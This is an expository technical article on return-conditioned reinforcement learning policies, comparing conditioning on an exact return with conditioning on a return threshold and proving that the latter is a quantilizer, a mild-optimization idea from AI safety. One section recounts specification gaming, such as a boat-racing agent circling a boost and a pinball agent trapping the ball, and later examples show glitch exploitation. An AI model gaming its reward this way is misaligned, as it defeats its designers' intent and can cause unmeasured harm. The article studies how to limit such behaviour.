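# Conditioning on an exact return or on a return threshold, and how each relates to quantilization

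## Return-conditioned policies and the idea of mild optimization

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A return-conditioned policy also takes as input the total reward, or return, that the user wants it to earn. It is trained on recordings of past behavior to predict what the recorded agents did when they earned a given return. The user then enters a target return, and the policy acts as those agents did when they earned it.

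A target r can mean that the user wants a return of exactly r or of at least r. Under the second reading, the policy closely resembles a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behavior instead of searching for the single best option. AI safety researchers study quantilizers as a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without pushing it to its extreme. Which reading of the target is milder depends a good deal on what "mild" means.

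### Demonstrations, returns and the base distribution

In an example courier game, the player delivers one parcel in each of two rounds, either by road, which earns 1 point, or across a park, which earns 2. If 100 people each play once and their games are recorded, the recordings are the demonstrations. A trajectory is one complete play, with its states (the courier's location and the round), actions and rewards. The return, written R, is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory.

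| Round 1, round 2 | Return | Plays out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| road, road | 2 | 50 |
| road, park | 3 | 20 |
| park, road | 3 | 20 |
| park, park | 4 | 10 |

The last column gives the base distribution β, which is the distribution of behavior in the data before conditioning on a particular score. It includes the behavior of both good and bad players.

### Training the policy and giving it a target

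An engineer first labels every step in the recordings with the return that the play eventually earned. A program then trains on these steps by supervised learning, in which it sees many questions with their answers and learns to predict the answers. One question might be which route the player chose in round 1 of a play that ended on 3 points. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) explain the reasoning in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. A play that earned 3 points is a perfect example of how to score 3, though it may be a poor example of how to score as much as possible. The engineer can therefore use every recording, including weak ones, and needs no expert.

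For the courier, the right predictions come from counting. Forty plays earned 3 points, and in twenty of them the player opened with the park, so with a target of 3 the policy should open with the park half the time. With a target of 4 it should always do so, and with a target of 2 never. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a ratio. Leaving out the time limit that their commands also carry, it is

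P(a | s, R = r) = N(s, a, r) / N(s, r)

where N(s, r) is the number of recorded stretches of play that start in state s and earn r, and N(s, a, r) is the number of those that open with action a. Bayes' rule gives the same quantity a second form, which *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states for continuous returns, with densities in place of the last two probabilities:

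P(a | s, R = r) = β(a | s) × P(R = r | s, a) / P(R = r | s)

Conditioning on a return of r multiplies the demonstrators' probability of taking an action by the ratio of the probability of r after that action to the overall probability of r. For example, 30% of players opened with the park. Two thirds of them finished on 3 points, compared with 40% of all players, so conditioning on 3 points raises the share of park openings from 0.3 to 0.3 × (0.667 / 0.4) = 0.5. An action that no demonstrator took has probability zero for every target return.

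Counting fails in any game of realistic size, because most combinations of situation and target never occur in the data. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate the ratio. They want it to generalize, just as someone who has hit a ball a few times should be able to work out that more speed takes more force. But the guarantee about untried actions holds for the ratio, and a network that generalizes can violate it. If the user enters 5 in the courier game, the ratio is zero divided by zero, but a network will still output a route.

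While the policy acts, Srivastava and colleagues subtract the reward from the target after each step, so the input is always the return-to-go, the part of the target still to be earned. Users tend to start with a large target. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the procedure as simply entering the maximum reward. When Srivastava and colleagues collect new data, they draw targets between the average return of their best past episodes and one standard deviation above it. So people who enter an exact number often mean only that they want as high a score as possible.

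### Upside-down reinforcement learning and the Decision Transformer

The method dates from December 2019. Programs usually predicted rewards from situations and actions, but *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) reversed this by taking rewards as input and outputting actions. Srivastava and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, built the first practical version, while Kumar and colleagues were working on their own closely related algorithm.

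Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, then applied the idea to the transformer, the network architecture behind language models, and trained it on sequences of returns, states and actions. In their Atari experiments, the demonstrator was another program, and the data were 500,000 of the 50 million game steps it had played while learning. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, the transformer reached about 268 in Breakout with the return input and 139 without it, and in Pong 106 against 85. In Qbert the input made no visible difference (15 against 17). With three runs per game and a spread of almost 100 points in the Breakout figure, these results suggest only a tendency.

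The approach is still in use in 2026. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it a full chapter, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) builds on the Decision Transformer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) places it in the same family as the common practice of fine-tuning language models on their own best answers.

Schmidhuber's default command, "get so much reward within so much time", is exact. The program learns it from examples in which the target equals the reward that the recorded stretch earned. Schmidhuber also adds a separate command to obtain more than a given reward. It has its own on/off input, normally off, and its training examples pair each recorded stretch with a target of half its actual reward, or three quarters, or seven eighths, and so on. Schmidhuber notes that the trajectories satisfying "more than" typically far outnumber those that hit a reward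 exactly. This training only roughly implements "at least r", because a stretch that earned 8 points serves as an example for the targets 4, 6 and 7 but not for 5, and the network has to interpolate between them. Srivastava and colleagues implemented only the exact command, and Chen and colleagues also train on the return that each trajectory actually earned.

### When the score leaves something out

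A score covers only what its designer thought to count. The courier's points don't reflect damage to the flower beds in the park, which a player tramples on every crossing. Harm that the return does not measure is called the hidden cost, written c, and is zero or positive by convention.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, collects cases in which a program found a high score that its designers did not want. One program, playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners, circled to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. In a video pinball game, a learning program trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, describes a graver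 hypothetical in which an agent tries to win money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

All of these are maximizers, or close to it. A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected score, however strange the option is. The obvious alternative is a satisficer, which accepts any option that meets a fixed standard. The article *Mild optimization* gives the example of an artificial agent whose job is to paint one car pink. The agent gets full marks as soon as one car is pink, and nothing more for a second car. A maximizer still prefers a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 to one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so it can always gain from more effort. A satisficer might instead accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It has no need to do more than that, but it could still choose an extreme plan, since a score of 0.99999999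 also meets the standard. Handing the whole job to a maximizer probably meets it too.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in the paper that MIRI was announcing. It samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by a utility function. With q = 0.5 and the return as the utility, a quantilizer in the courier game draws from the best fifty plays, which gives road then park 40% of the time, park then road 40%, and park twice 20%. It does not favor the highest-scoring plays within that half. MIRI presents this as a way to make satisficing precise that also answers the problem of the hired maximizer. If handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer will rarely or never do it. That answer depends heavily on the base distribution being sensible.

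### Four criteria of mildness

"Mild" can refer to several properties, and a method can have one without the others. Four of these properties matter for comparing exact-return targets with return thresholds.

1. The policy stays close to the base distribution. A natural measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a behavior is under the new distribution than under the base distribution. A target of exactly 3 raises "road, park" from 0.2 to 0.5, a ratio of 2.5. A target of 4 raises "park, park" from 0.1 to 1, a ratio of 10. Closeness is worth having because demonstrations carry wishes that nobody wrote into the score. If most players keep off the flower beds, a policy that stays near them mostly will too.

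2. There is a guaranteed limit on hidden cost. Here the concern is the worst case, and the limit has to hold although nobody can measure the cost. MIRI reports a bound of this type from Taylor's paper: a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. The bound is relative, so it is worth little if the demonstrators themselves did a lot of harm. Carey also shows that it depends on what the score omits. It holds when the omitted part can be arbitrarily bad but only limitedly good, and fails when the omitted part has no limit in either direction.

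3. The policy does not push beyond what the user asked. This is the pink car: paint one, then stop. A courier whose instructions are to earn 3 points meets this criterion by earning 3 and breaks it by working towards 4. It differs from closeness, since a policy could aim for a modest total by means that no demonstrator ever used.

4. The policy behaves harmlessly when it cannot meet the target. Unreachable targets are a normal part of the method. Schmidhuber suggests, as one option, asking for twice the highest reward ever achieved. Srivastava and colleagues had to cap the target during evaluation, because a negative reward raises the amount still to be earned, sometimes beyond anything possible. They saw this in one common benchmark, LunarLander. A policy might respond to such a target by acting like an average demonstrator, or by doing something with no precedent in the data, and only the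 former is mild.

Mild optimization gives up some of the possible improvement, sometimes nearly all of it. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and a demonstrator who plays them equally often. A policy that imitates only the winning pulls chooses the better machine 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always playing the better machine would raise it to 0.505, so the imitator stays very close to the demonstrator and gets 1% of the available gain.

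In the courier game, forty recordings earned exactly 3 points and fifty earned at least 3. A user who enters 3 has not specified whether the policy should imitate the first group ("exactly r") or the second ("at least r"), and the four criteria may not all favor the same choice.

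## Conditioning on exactly a return and on at least a return

Each request keeps some of the recordings and discards the rest. The policy should then act as in a recording picked at random from those that remain.

### Two distributions over whole plays

Let β(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the base distribution, and let β(R = r) be the probability of earning r. Exact conditioning gives every trajectory that earns r the probability

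β(τ | R = r) = β(τ) / β(R = r)

and every other trajectory zero. Threshold conditioning gives every trajectory that earns r or more the probability

β(τ | R ≥ r) = β(τ) / β(R ≥ r)

and the rest zero. The division scales the surviving probabilities up until they add to 1. With r = 3 in the courier game, the divisors are 0.4 and 0.5. "Road, park", which the exact request raises from 0.2 to 0.5, therefore rises only to 0.4 under the threshold. "Park, park" drops from 0.1 to 0 under the exact request and rises to 0.2 under the threshold.

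The two requests are equivalent at the highest return in the data, because no play scored higher. With a target of 4, both select parking twice. No play earned exactly 2.5, so conditioning on exactly 2.5 is undefined, while conditioning on at least 2.5 is the same as conditioning on at least 3. Above the highest recorded return, both formulas divide by zero.

The threshold version is the one that connects to quantilizers, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned model of the data as a natural way to build a quantilizer. These formulas all describe complete plays. But a policy that picks one action at a time can reproduce them as long as the game involves no luck.

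The two distributions are closely related. Of the fifty plays that earned at least 3, forty earned 3 and ten earned 4. Drawing one of the fifty at random is therefore the same as choosing a score, 3 with probability 0.8 or 4 with probability 0.2, and then drawing a play with that score. In general,

β(τ | R ≥ r) = Σ w(r') × β(τ | R = r'), summed over all r' ≥ r, with w(r') = β(R = r') / β(R ≥ r)

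Conditioning on a return of at least r gives a weighted average of the exact-return conditionals from r upward. The weights are the demonstrators' frequencies of each return, rescaled to add to 1. For a trajectory τ that earned r' ≥ r, only the term for r' is nonzero. In that term, β(R = r') appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves β(τ) / β(R ≥ r), which is the trajectory's probability under threshold conditioning.

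### Returns on a continuous scale

Suppose the courier's score also falls slightly with delivery time, measured to the thousandth of a second. Probably no two of the 100 plays now share a score, so a target of 2.817 matches one play or none. If the return is continuous, any single value has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. Conditioning on a return of at least r avoids this problem, because such returns have positive probability for any r below the top of the range.

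The usual repair is to condition on a narrow band, from r − h to r + h, and let h shrink. The probability of landing in a narrow band is roughly its width times the probability density at r, written f(r). For an action a in situation s this gives

P(a | s, R within h of r) ≈ β(a | s) × 2h f(r | s, a) / (2h f(r | s))

The widths cancel, which leaves the ratio of densities that *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses as its definition. The paper notes that this ratio can still be ill-defined, for instance where the density at r is zero, and applies the formula only where it is well defined.

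No finite set of recordings reaches that limit, so an engineer also has to use recordings with neighboring returns. One way is to sort returns into bins. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) uses bins of width 1 between −20 and 100 for a single transformer that plays 41 Atari games. A network that takes the return as an ordinary number learns from neighboring returns without anyone choosing a width, because similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes an advantage of this approach, which is that recordings with low returns can help the model learn about high ones if the class of policies is small and well structured. The disadvantage is that the network conditions on returns near r instead of exactly r, and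 nobody knows how wide that range is.

Using a band can also move the average return away from the target. In the two-round game, a band of one point on either side of 3 includes all 100 plays, and their average is 2.6. Where higher scores are rarer, a symmetric band around r contains more plays below r than above it. *A Provable Approach* uses a continuity assumption in its theorem on how closely actual returns follow the target, requiring the density to change little in a small neighborhood of the target. According to the paper, the earlier analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues effectively covers only discrete rewards.

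### One dataset under four weightings

Once the scores are discrete again, exact and threshold conditioning differ only in how much weight they give each return. Among trajectories with the same return, both keep the demonstrators' proportions. Many other methods have this property, and all of them fit one formula:

π(τ) = β(τ) × g(R(τ)) / Z

Here g assigns a weight to each return, and Z, the average of g over the demonstrations, makes the probabilities add to 1. Exact conditioning sets g to 1 at r and 0 elsewhere. Threshold conditioning sets it to 1 from r upward. Band conditioning sets it to 1 between a lower and an upper limit, which can express a request such as "a decent score, but nothing suspiciously high". Exponential weighting sets g(R) = exp(R/λ), so each extra point of return multiplies the weight by exp(1/λ).

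In the two-round game, both routes to 3 points are equally common, so the preserved proportions are hard to see. The table below therefore uses a three-round version with 100 invented plays. The exponential column uses λ ≈ 1.44, so each extra point doubles the weight.

| Route | Return | Demonstrators | Exactly 4 | At least 4 | 4 or 5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| road, road, road | 3 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.4% |
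| road, road, park | 4 | 15% | 50% | 25% | 30% | 11.5% |
| road, park, road | 4 | 10% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 20% | 7.7% |
| park, road, road | 4 | 5% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 10% | 3.8% |
| road, park, park | 5 | 12% | 0 | 20% | 24% | 18.5% |
| park, road, park | 5 | 6% | 0 | 10% | 12% | 9.2% |
| park, park, road | 5 | 2% | 0 | 3.3% | 4% | 3.1% |
| park, park, park | 6 | 10% | 0 | 16.7% | 0 | 30.8% |
| Average return | | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.67 | 4.4 | 4.77 |
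| Largest likelihood ratio | | 1 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2 | 3.08 |

The three routes that earn 4 points are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 in every column. So none of these methods can make one of those routes more likely relative to the others, even if it is much more considerate. At each score level, anything the score doesn't measure depends on the demonstrators' habits.

Conditioning on a return of exactly 4, which happens to equal the demonstrators' average, makes some routes more than three times as common but doesn't raise the average score. Conditioning on a return of at least 4 raises the average by two thirds of a point, with half the largest likelihood ratio. The ratio is halved because the threshold keeps sixty plays instead of thirty, and conditioning on an event multiplies the probability of each remaining trajectory by 1 / (probability of the event).

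The weighting can also change gradually with the return. Russo scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, labels each recording a success with probability equal to its return, and conditions on that label, which amounts to setting g(R) = R. Russo proves that this never lowers the expected return. Conditioning on a threshold has no such general guarantee, because when returns depend partly on luck, it can raise the chance of passing the threshold while lowering the average return.

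### Why the exponential weight is a penalized maximizer

The exponential weight looks like one more way to favor good plays, but it is also the solution to a maximization problem. The problem uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(τ) × log(π(τ) / β(τ))

It is zero when π equals β and positive otherwise. Now suppose an agent maximizes its expected return minus a penalty for moving away from the demonstrators:

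maximize E_π[R] − λ × KL(π ‖ β)

Let π* be the exponentially weighted distribution, π*(τ) = β(τ) exp(R(τ)/λ) / Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(τ) = λ × (log π*(τ) − log β(τ) + log Z). If this expression replaces R in the objective, the terms in log β cancel, and for any π the result is

E_π[R] − λ × KL(π ‖ β) = λ log Z − λ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The term λ log Z does not depend on π. The other term is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so the exponential weighting is the unique solution to the penalized problem.

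The three-round game confirms this. The exponential weighting scores highest on the penalized objective, with 4.38 points, compared with 4.00 for the demonstrators, 3.93 for "at least 4" and 2.26 for "exactly 4". It also earns more points than "at least 4", 4.77 against 4.67, with about half the KL divergence. Judged by KL divergence alone, the exponential weighting looks gentler.

A rare, extreme score reverses that impression. Suppose one play in a thousand triggers a glitch that awards 20 points, and the other 999 are distributed as before. Under "at least 4", the glitch turns up about once in 600 plays. Under the exponential weight, it turns up in 98% of plays, because always using it gains 16 points over the demonstrators' average for a penalty of only λ × ln(1000), or about 10 points. The threshold gives 20 points the same weight as 4, whereas the exponential weight keeps rising up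 to the highest return in the data. As λ shrinks toward zero, exponential weighting turns into plain maximization.

Kumar and colleagues derive the same form from a slightly different problem, in which the KL divergence must stay under a fixed limit and that limit determines λ. They then split the solution into two factors:

π*(τ | R) = β(τ | R) and π*(R) ∝ β(R) × exp(R/λ)

Among trajectories with the same return, behavior is distributed as it was in the data, and only the distribution of returns changes. An engineer can therefore train a single model on exact returns and weight the returns later, when the policy needs a target.

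### Getting a threshold out of a model trained on exact returns

Suppose a model has learned to imitate plays of any given return, and the user wants at least 4 points in the three-round game. Of the sixty plays that qualify, thirty earned 4 points, twenty earned 5 and ten earned 6. Following the averaging formula, the program draws a target before each episode, choosing 4 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/3 or 6 with probability 1/6, and gives it to the model as an exact command. Over many episodes, the behavior matches the "at least 4" column of the table.

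To match conditioning on a return of at least 4, the target return has to be drawn as often as it occurs among the returns of 4 or more in the data. A user who always enters 4 gets the "exactly 4" column, and one who always enters 6 gets a courier who always crosses the park. Choosing evenly among 4, 5 and 6 gives three park crossings a third of the time, twice as often as conditioning on the threshold does.

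Redrawing the target in the middle of an episode can also produce one that is no longer reachable. After two road deliveries the final score can only be 3 or 4, but a fresh draw from the original list might give a target of 6. A redraw is harmless if it comes from the returns that demonstrators went on to earn from the current situation, restricted to those that meet the threshold. In a game without luck, this gives the same distribution over whole plays as drawing the target once at the start.

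Several systems already use this two-step procedure, but with exponential weights instead of a threshold. While collecting data, Kumar and colleagues draw one target per episode from a bell curve that they keep shifting toward the higher returns seen so far. For evaluation, they fix the target at one standard deviation above the curve's mean, so the policy is again conditioned on an exact return. Lee and colleagues have the transformer predict a distribution over returns at every step, tilt it toward high values, draw a target, and then draw an action for that target. The weight they give the highest possible return is e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight they give the lowest.

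The tilt matters a lot when the training trajectories vary in quality, as they do in *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023), where a language model plays text adventure games. Without a tilt, the model picks the return that was most common in training and does poorly. With a strong tilt, it does as well as a model that receives the game's maximum score as its target, without needing to be told that maximum. The best shape for the weight is less clear. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) estimates from data how likely each return is to come from an expert. In the game Amidar it finds a shape closer to a bell curve, so it sets targets separately for each game.

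A more direct way to apply a return threshold is top-% cloning, which trains only on the chosen percentage of recordings with the highest returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call it the closest algorithm to return conditioning. They note that cloning the top 10% uses a tenth of the data and yields one policy with one threshold. A return-conditioned model uses all of the data and accepts any target after training, but it has to learn a more complicated function.

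A single model can also be trained on both requests. *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2022) adds an input that can mean "less than", "exactly" or "more than" the stated return. The method pairs each episode in a training batch with another at random and compares their returns to choose the label. If one episode provides the number in the command and the other provides the action, the examples for "more than 2" are the actions of all episodes that returned more than 2, in their original proportions, which is threshold conditioning with a strict inequality.

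Their simplest test was a choice among six levers, where lever i always pays i points. "Exactly" commands worked as intended, but "more than" commands led mostly to lever 6, whatever the number. If the six levers had been equally common in the data, "more than 2" should have spread the choices evenly over levers 3 to 6. The authors suspect the cause was the training data, a store of only 100 episodes that filled up with high returns as the program kept commanding higher ones. If they are right, the network may have correctly conditioned a base distribution that had drifted toward lever 6.

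### Conditioning on success and maximizing its probability

A return-conditioned policy reproduces the mix of actions found in past plays that hit the target. This mix can be very different from the choice of an agent trying to hit the target, which would pick whichever action makes the target most likely.

Suppose two options are equally common in the data, and the first reaches r 90% of the time and the second 30%. In 100 plays of each, the first succeeds 90 times and the second 30 times. The first accounts for 90 of the 120 successes, so a policy conditioned on reaching r chooses it 75% of the time, while a maximizer always chooses it. The demonstrators reached r in 60% of their plays, the conditioned policy reaches it in 75%, and the maximizer in 90%.

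For a threshold, the rule for a single action has the same form as the one for an exact return:

P(a | s, R ≥ r) = β(a | s) × P(R ≥ r | s, a) / P(R ≥ r | s)

A maximizer ranks actions only by P(R ≥ r | s, a). Conditioning multiplies this probability by how often the demonstrators took the action, so a good action that few of them tried stays uncommon. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which the two effects cancel. One action scores 1 point with probability 0.9, but demonstrators take it only 10% of the time. The other scores 1 point with probability 0.1, and they take it 90% of the time. Successes from each action make up 9% of all plays, so conditioning on success picks the better action exactly half the time. They state the result for any small probability in place of 0.1. The only possible scores are 0 and 1, so "exactly 1" and "at least 1" are the same condition.

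*R2L* (2025) adds to the state the amount that the agent must still earn, then searches for the policy that maximizes the probability of earning at least r. The added input resembles the return-to-go of a return-conditioned policy, and threshold conditioning uses the same event, a return of at least r. But the search has no base distribution to keep the policy close to what demonstrators do.

Conditioning does solve an optimization problem of its own, with a tighter constraint. Russo proves that the conditioned policy achieves, to a first approximation, the largest improvement in success rate among policies within a certain χ² (chi-squared) divergence of the demonstrators. This divergence is the variance of the likelihood ratio. The data determine the limit, which at each state is the standard deviation of success rates across actions, divided by their average, then squared. In the example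 with 90% and 30%, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the average 0.6, so the limit is 0.25. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their variance is also 0.25. The success rate rises from 60% to 75%, a relative gain of 25%. Russo proves that these three numbers agree in general, when the gain is measured for a change of policy at that one state.

For rare actions, the χ² limit is much stricter than a KL limit of fixed size. If demonstrators take an action with probability δ, the highest probability a policy can give it shrinks in proportion to √δ under χ², but only to 1 / log(1/δ) under KL. For an action taken once in 10,000 times, these are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constant factors.

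The gap between conditioning and maximizing narrows if the conditioned policy generates the next round of data. In the example with 90% and 30%, each round multiplies the odds of the better option by three, so its share goes from 50% to 75%, then 90%, then 96%, whereas with fixed data it stays at 75%. Russo shows that no round makes the policy worse, but leaves open how the process converges in general.

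## When a return threshold gives a quantilizer

Conditioning on a return of at least r keeps the highest-scoring fraction of plays and preserves their relative probabilities. A quantilizer does nearly the same. Whether the two match exactly depends on how the quantilizer handles ties and what it ranks.

### The definition, and a problem with ties

Carey writes out in full how a quantilizer samples from the top share q of its options, ranked by a utility function U. The first step is to find the cutoff M, which is the smallest value for which the options scoring above M have a total base probability of at most q. The quantilizer then chooses option x with probability

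- β(x) / q, if x scores above M
- whatever probability is left over, if x is the option at the cutoff
- 0, if x ranks below the cutoff

With q = 1, the quantilizer is the same as the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it ends up choosing the best option in the base distribution. No option becomes more than 1/q times as probable as it was in the base distribution, and Taylor's limit on hidden cost follows from that cap.

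Ties complicate the second line. In the two-round courier game, suppose q = 0.3. Only 10% of plays earn more than 3 points and 50% earn more than 2, so the cutoff is 3. "Park, park" gets probability 0.1 / 0.3, or one third, which leaves two thirds for the two routes that earn 3. Carey, following Taylor, lets the designer put tied options in any order. If "park, road" comes first, it gets the whole two thirds and "road, park" gets nothing, and the opposite order reverses this. If crossing in round 1 does more damage than crossing in round 2, this arbitrary choice of order changes how much harm the courier does.

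A definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the arbitrary choice. Options at the cutoff share the remainder in proportion to their base probabilities:

Q(x) = (β(x) / q) × (q − β(U > M)) / β(U = M), if U(x) = M

For the courier, this is (0.2 / 0.3) × (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.4, or one third, for each of the two routes. The rule fits conditioning better, because conditioning on the return also keeps the demonstrators' proportions among plays with equal scores.

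### The identity

Let the options be complete plays, let the utility be the return, and set q = β(R ≥ r), the base probability of earning at least r. If 0 < q < 1 and returns are discrete, the q-quantilizer is the same distribution as β conditioned on R ≥ r.

To prove it, let s be the highest return in the data that is still below r. The plays that earn more than s are exactly the plays that earn at least r, so β(R > s) = q. For any value lower than s, the plays above it also include those that earned s, and their total probability is more than q. The cutoff M is therefore s. Every play that earns at least r lies above the cutoff and gets β(τ) / q. The group at the cutoff shares a remainder of q − β(R > s), which is zero, and all lower plays get zero as well. So

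Q(τ) = β(τ) / β(R ≥ r) for plays with R ≥ r, and 0 for the rest

which is the formula for threshold conditioning. If r is so low that every play qualifies, q is 1 and both sides equal the base distribution. With a continuous return, no group of plays sits exactly on the cutoff, and the result is the same.

In the courier game with r = 3, the cutoff is 2, and the fifty plays that earned 2 points get nothing.

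Conditioning on an exact return also gives a quantilizer, but for a different utility. Let U be 1 for plays that earn exactly r and 0 for all others, and let q be β(R = r). The same proof then gives each play that earns r the probability β(τ) / β(R = r). Conditioning on any event is quantilization for some utility function, so being a quantilizer is not by itself a reason to prefer a threshold. The threshold differs in that its utility is the return itself, which the user presumably wants to raise.

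### Which shares a threshold can reach

A threshold can only keep or drop a whole group of tied plays. The possible values of q are therefore 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the two-round game, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1 in the three-round game. No single threshold selects the top 30% of the two-round plays.

Drawing the threshold at random solves this. Let q₁ and q₂ be the nearest reachable shares on either side of q. If the program uses the threshold for q₂ with probability

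(q₂ / q) × (q − q₁) / (q₂ − q₁)

and otherwise the threshold for q₁, the result is the quantilizer with proportional tie-splitting. For q = 0.3 in the two-round game, the program should ask for at least 3 points five times in six and for at least 4 points one time in six. "Park, park" then has probability 5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 1, which is one third, as the definition requires.

Top-% cloning has the same issue, and engineers may not notice it. Cloning the top 30% of the 100 recordings takes the ten 4-point plays and twenty of the forty 3-point plays. Which twenty depends on how the sorting program orders equal scores. If it keeps tied plays in the order they were recorded, all twenty may come from the first few players, whose habits the clone will copy.

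The extreme case is a task with only two scores, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If demonstrators succeed 30% of the time, a return threshold can select only the top 30% of demonstrations or all of them. A 0.1-quantilizer that splits ties proportionally behaves like a 0.3-quantilizer, because all successes have the same score. A 0.1-quantilizer that orders ties arbitrarily samples from only a third of the successes, so it moves further from the demonstrators without succeeding more often.

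### A fixed return or a fixed share

Whether the user states r or the matching q makes no difference on a single dataset, but it matters when the data change. The table compares "at least 3 points" with "the top 50%" for three invented groups of 100 players of the two-round game.

| Players earning 2, 3 and 4 points | Average return, at least 3 | Largest likelihood ratio, at least 3 | Average return, top 50% | Largest likelihood ratio, top 50% |
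|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 9, 1 | 3.1 | 10 | 2.22 | 2 |
| 50, 40, 10 | 3.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 20, 40, 40 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3.8 | 2 |

A fixed r guarantees a minimum return, but how far the policy moves from the demonstrators varies. The threshold keeps few of the weak players' plays and nearly all of the strong players' plays. A fixed q caps the likelihood ratio at the same value for every dataset, but the minimum return varies. With the weak players, four fifths of the plays in the top 50% earned only 2 points. The choice depends on whether the user worries more about low returns or about moving too far from the demonstrators. It also matters when a policy's own plays are added to the data, because a fixed share then raises the minimum return as scores improve.

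A fixed return threshold r resembles a satisficer's standard. The satisficer in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* picks with equal probability among options whose expected utility is at least t. This rule is the same as conditioning on a return of at least t if the base distribution is also uniform and outcomes are deterministic. If the base distribution is not uniform, the two differ because threshold conditioning keeps the demonstrators' proportions among the options that meet the threshold.

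Both methods also fail when no option reaches the standard, because the satisficer's formula then gives every option zero probability and threshold conditioning is undefined. A quantilizer with a fixed q avoids this problem because there is always a top fraction q, such as the top 10%.

Researchers sometimes use the word "quantilizer" when the designer fixes a reward threshold rather than a share. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that see a false reward in some states. Its "quantilising agent" explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The share of states that meet this threshold depends on the environment.

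Under the paper's assumptions, the best δ is 1 − √(k/N), where k is the number of corrupt states and N is the number of all states. With one corrupt state in 100, δ should be 0.9, and with four it should be 0.8. More corruption requires a lower δ because a larger pool of candidates dilutes the corrupt ones. If there are at least as many corrupt states as candidates, the paper's performance guarantee is empty, since every candidate might be corrupt. The protection therefore depends on the share of states that meet the threshold, even though the designer sets the threshold as a reward.

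Another design sets the return threshold r at a fixed fraction of the best available score, say 80%. This helps when good results are very rare. Suppose one demonstrator in a thousand solves a hard task and the others score nothing. A 0.1-quantilizer then solves the task in only 1% of its attempts, because nearly all of the top 10% are failures. The 80% threshold keeps only the successes.

The same rule is dangerous when the best score comes from a glitch. In the three-round game with a glitch that awards 20 points once in a thousand plays, 80% of the maximum is 16 points, and only plays that use the glitch score above that. Conditioning on this threshold therefore always selects the glitch, while the 0.1-quantilizer uses it 1% of the time. The two situations are mathematically the same because in both, one play in a thousand scores far above the rest, and we can't tell from the scores alone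 whether that play is a real success or an exploit.

The rule based on the maximum is more attractive when the score has a known ceiling and the designer has made sure that some safe plan comes close to it. If the task is to paint one car pink, the designer can leave paint and a brush next to the car. At least one safe plan then scores close to the maximum, and many small variations on it probably do too, so a random choice among near-perfect plans is likely to pick one of these. This still relies on people judging correctly that a safe plan exists.

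### Expected and realized returns

The proof treats a complete play as an option the agent can choose. But when luck is involved, the agent chooses only actions, and the same action can lead to different plays. Taylor's quantilizer, as MIRI summarizes it, ranks actions by their expected utility before acting, whereas a return threshold selects plays by the return they actually received, which depends partly on luck.

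Suppose the demonstrators choose equally often between a safe option that always gives 10 points and a lottery that gives 100 points one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. The lottery gives 1 point on average. On average, 200 plays include 100 safe choices, one lottery win and 99 lottery losses.

| Rule | Probability of choosing the lottery | Average points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 50% | 5.5 |
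| Top half of actions by expected return | 0% | 10 |
| Return of exactly 10 | 0% | 10 |
| Return of at least 10 | 1% | 9.9 |
| Return of at least 100 | 100% | 1 |

A quantilizer that ranks actions by expected return chooses the safe option for every q up to 0.5. Conditioning on a return of at least 10 gives nearly the same policy, because only one of the 101 qualifying plays is a winning ticket. At any threshold above 10 and up to 100, only the winning ticket qualifies, so a policy that copies that play always buys a ticket.

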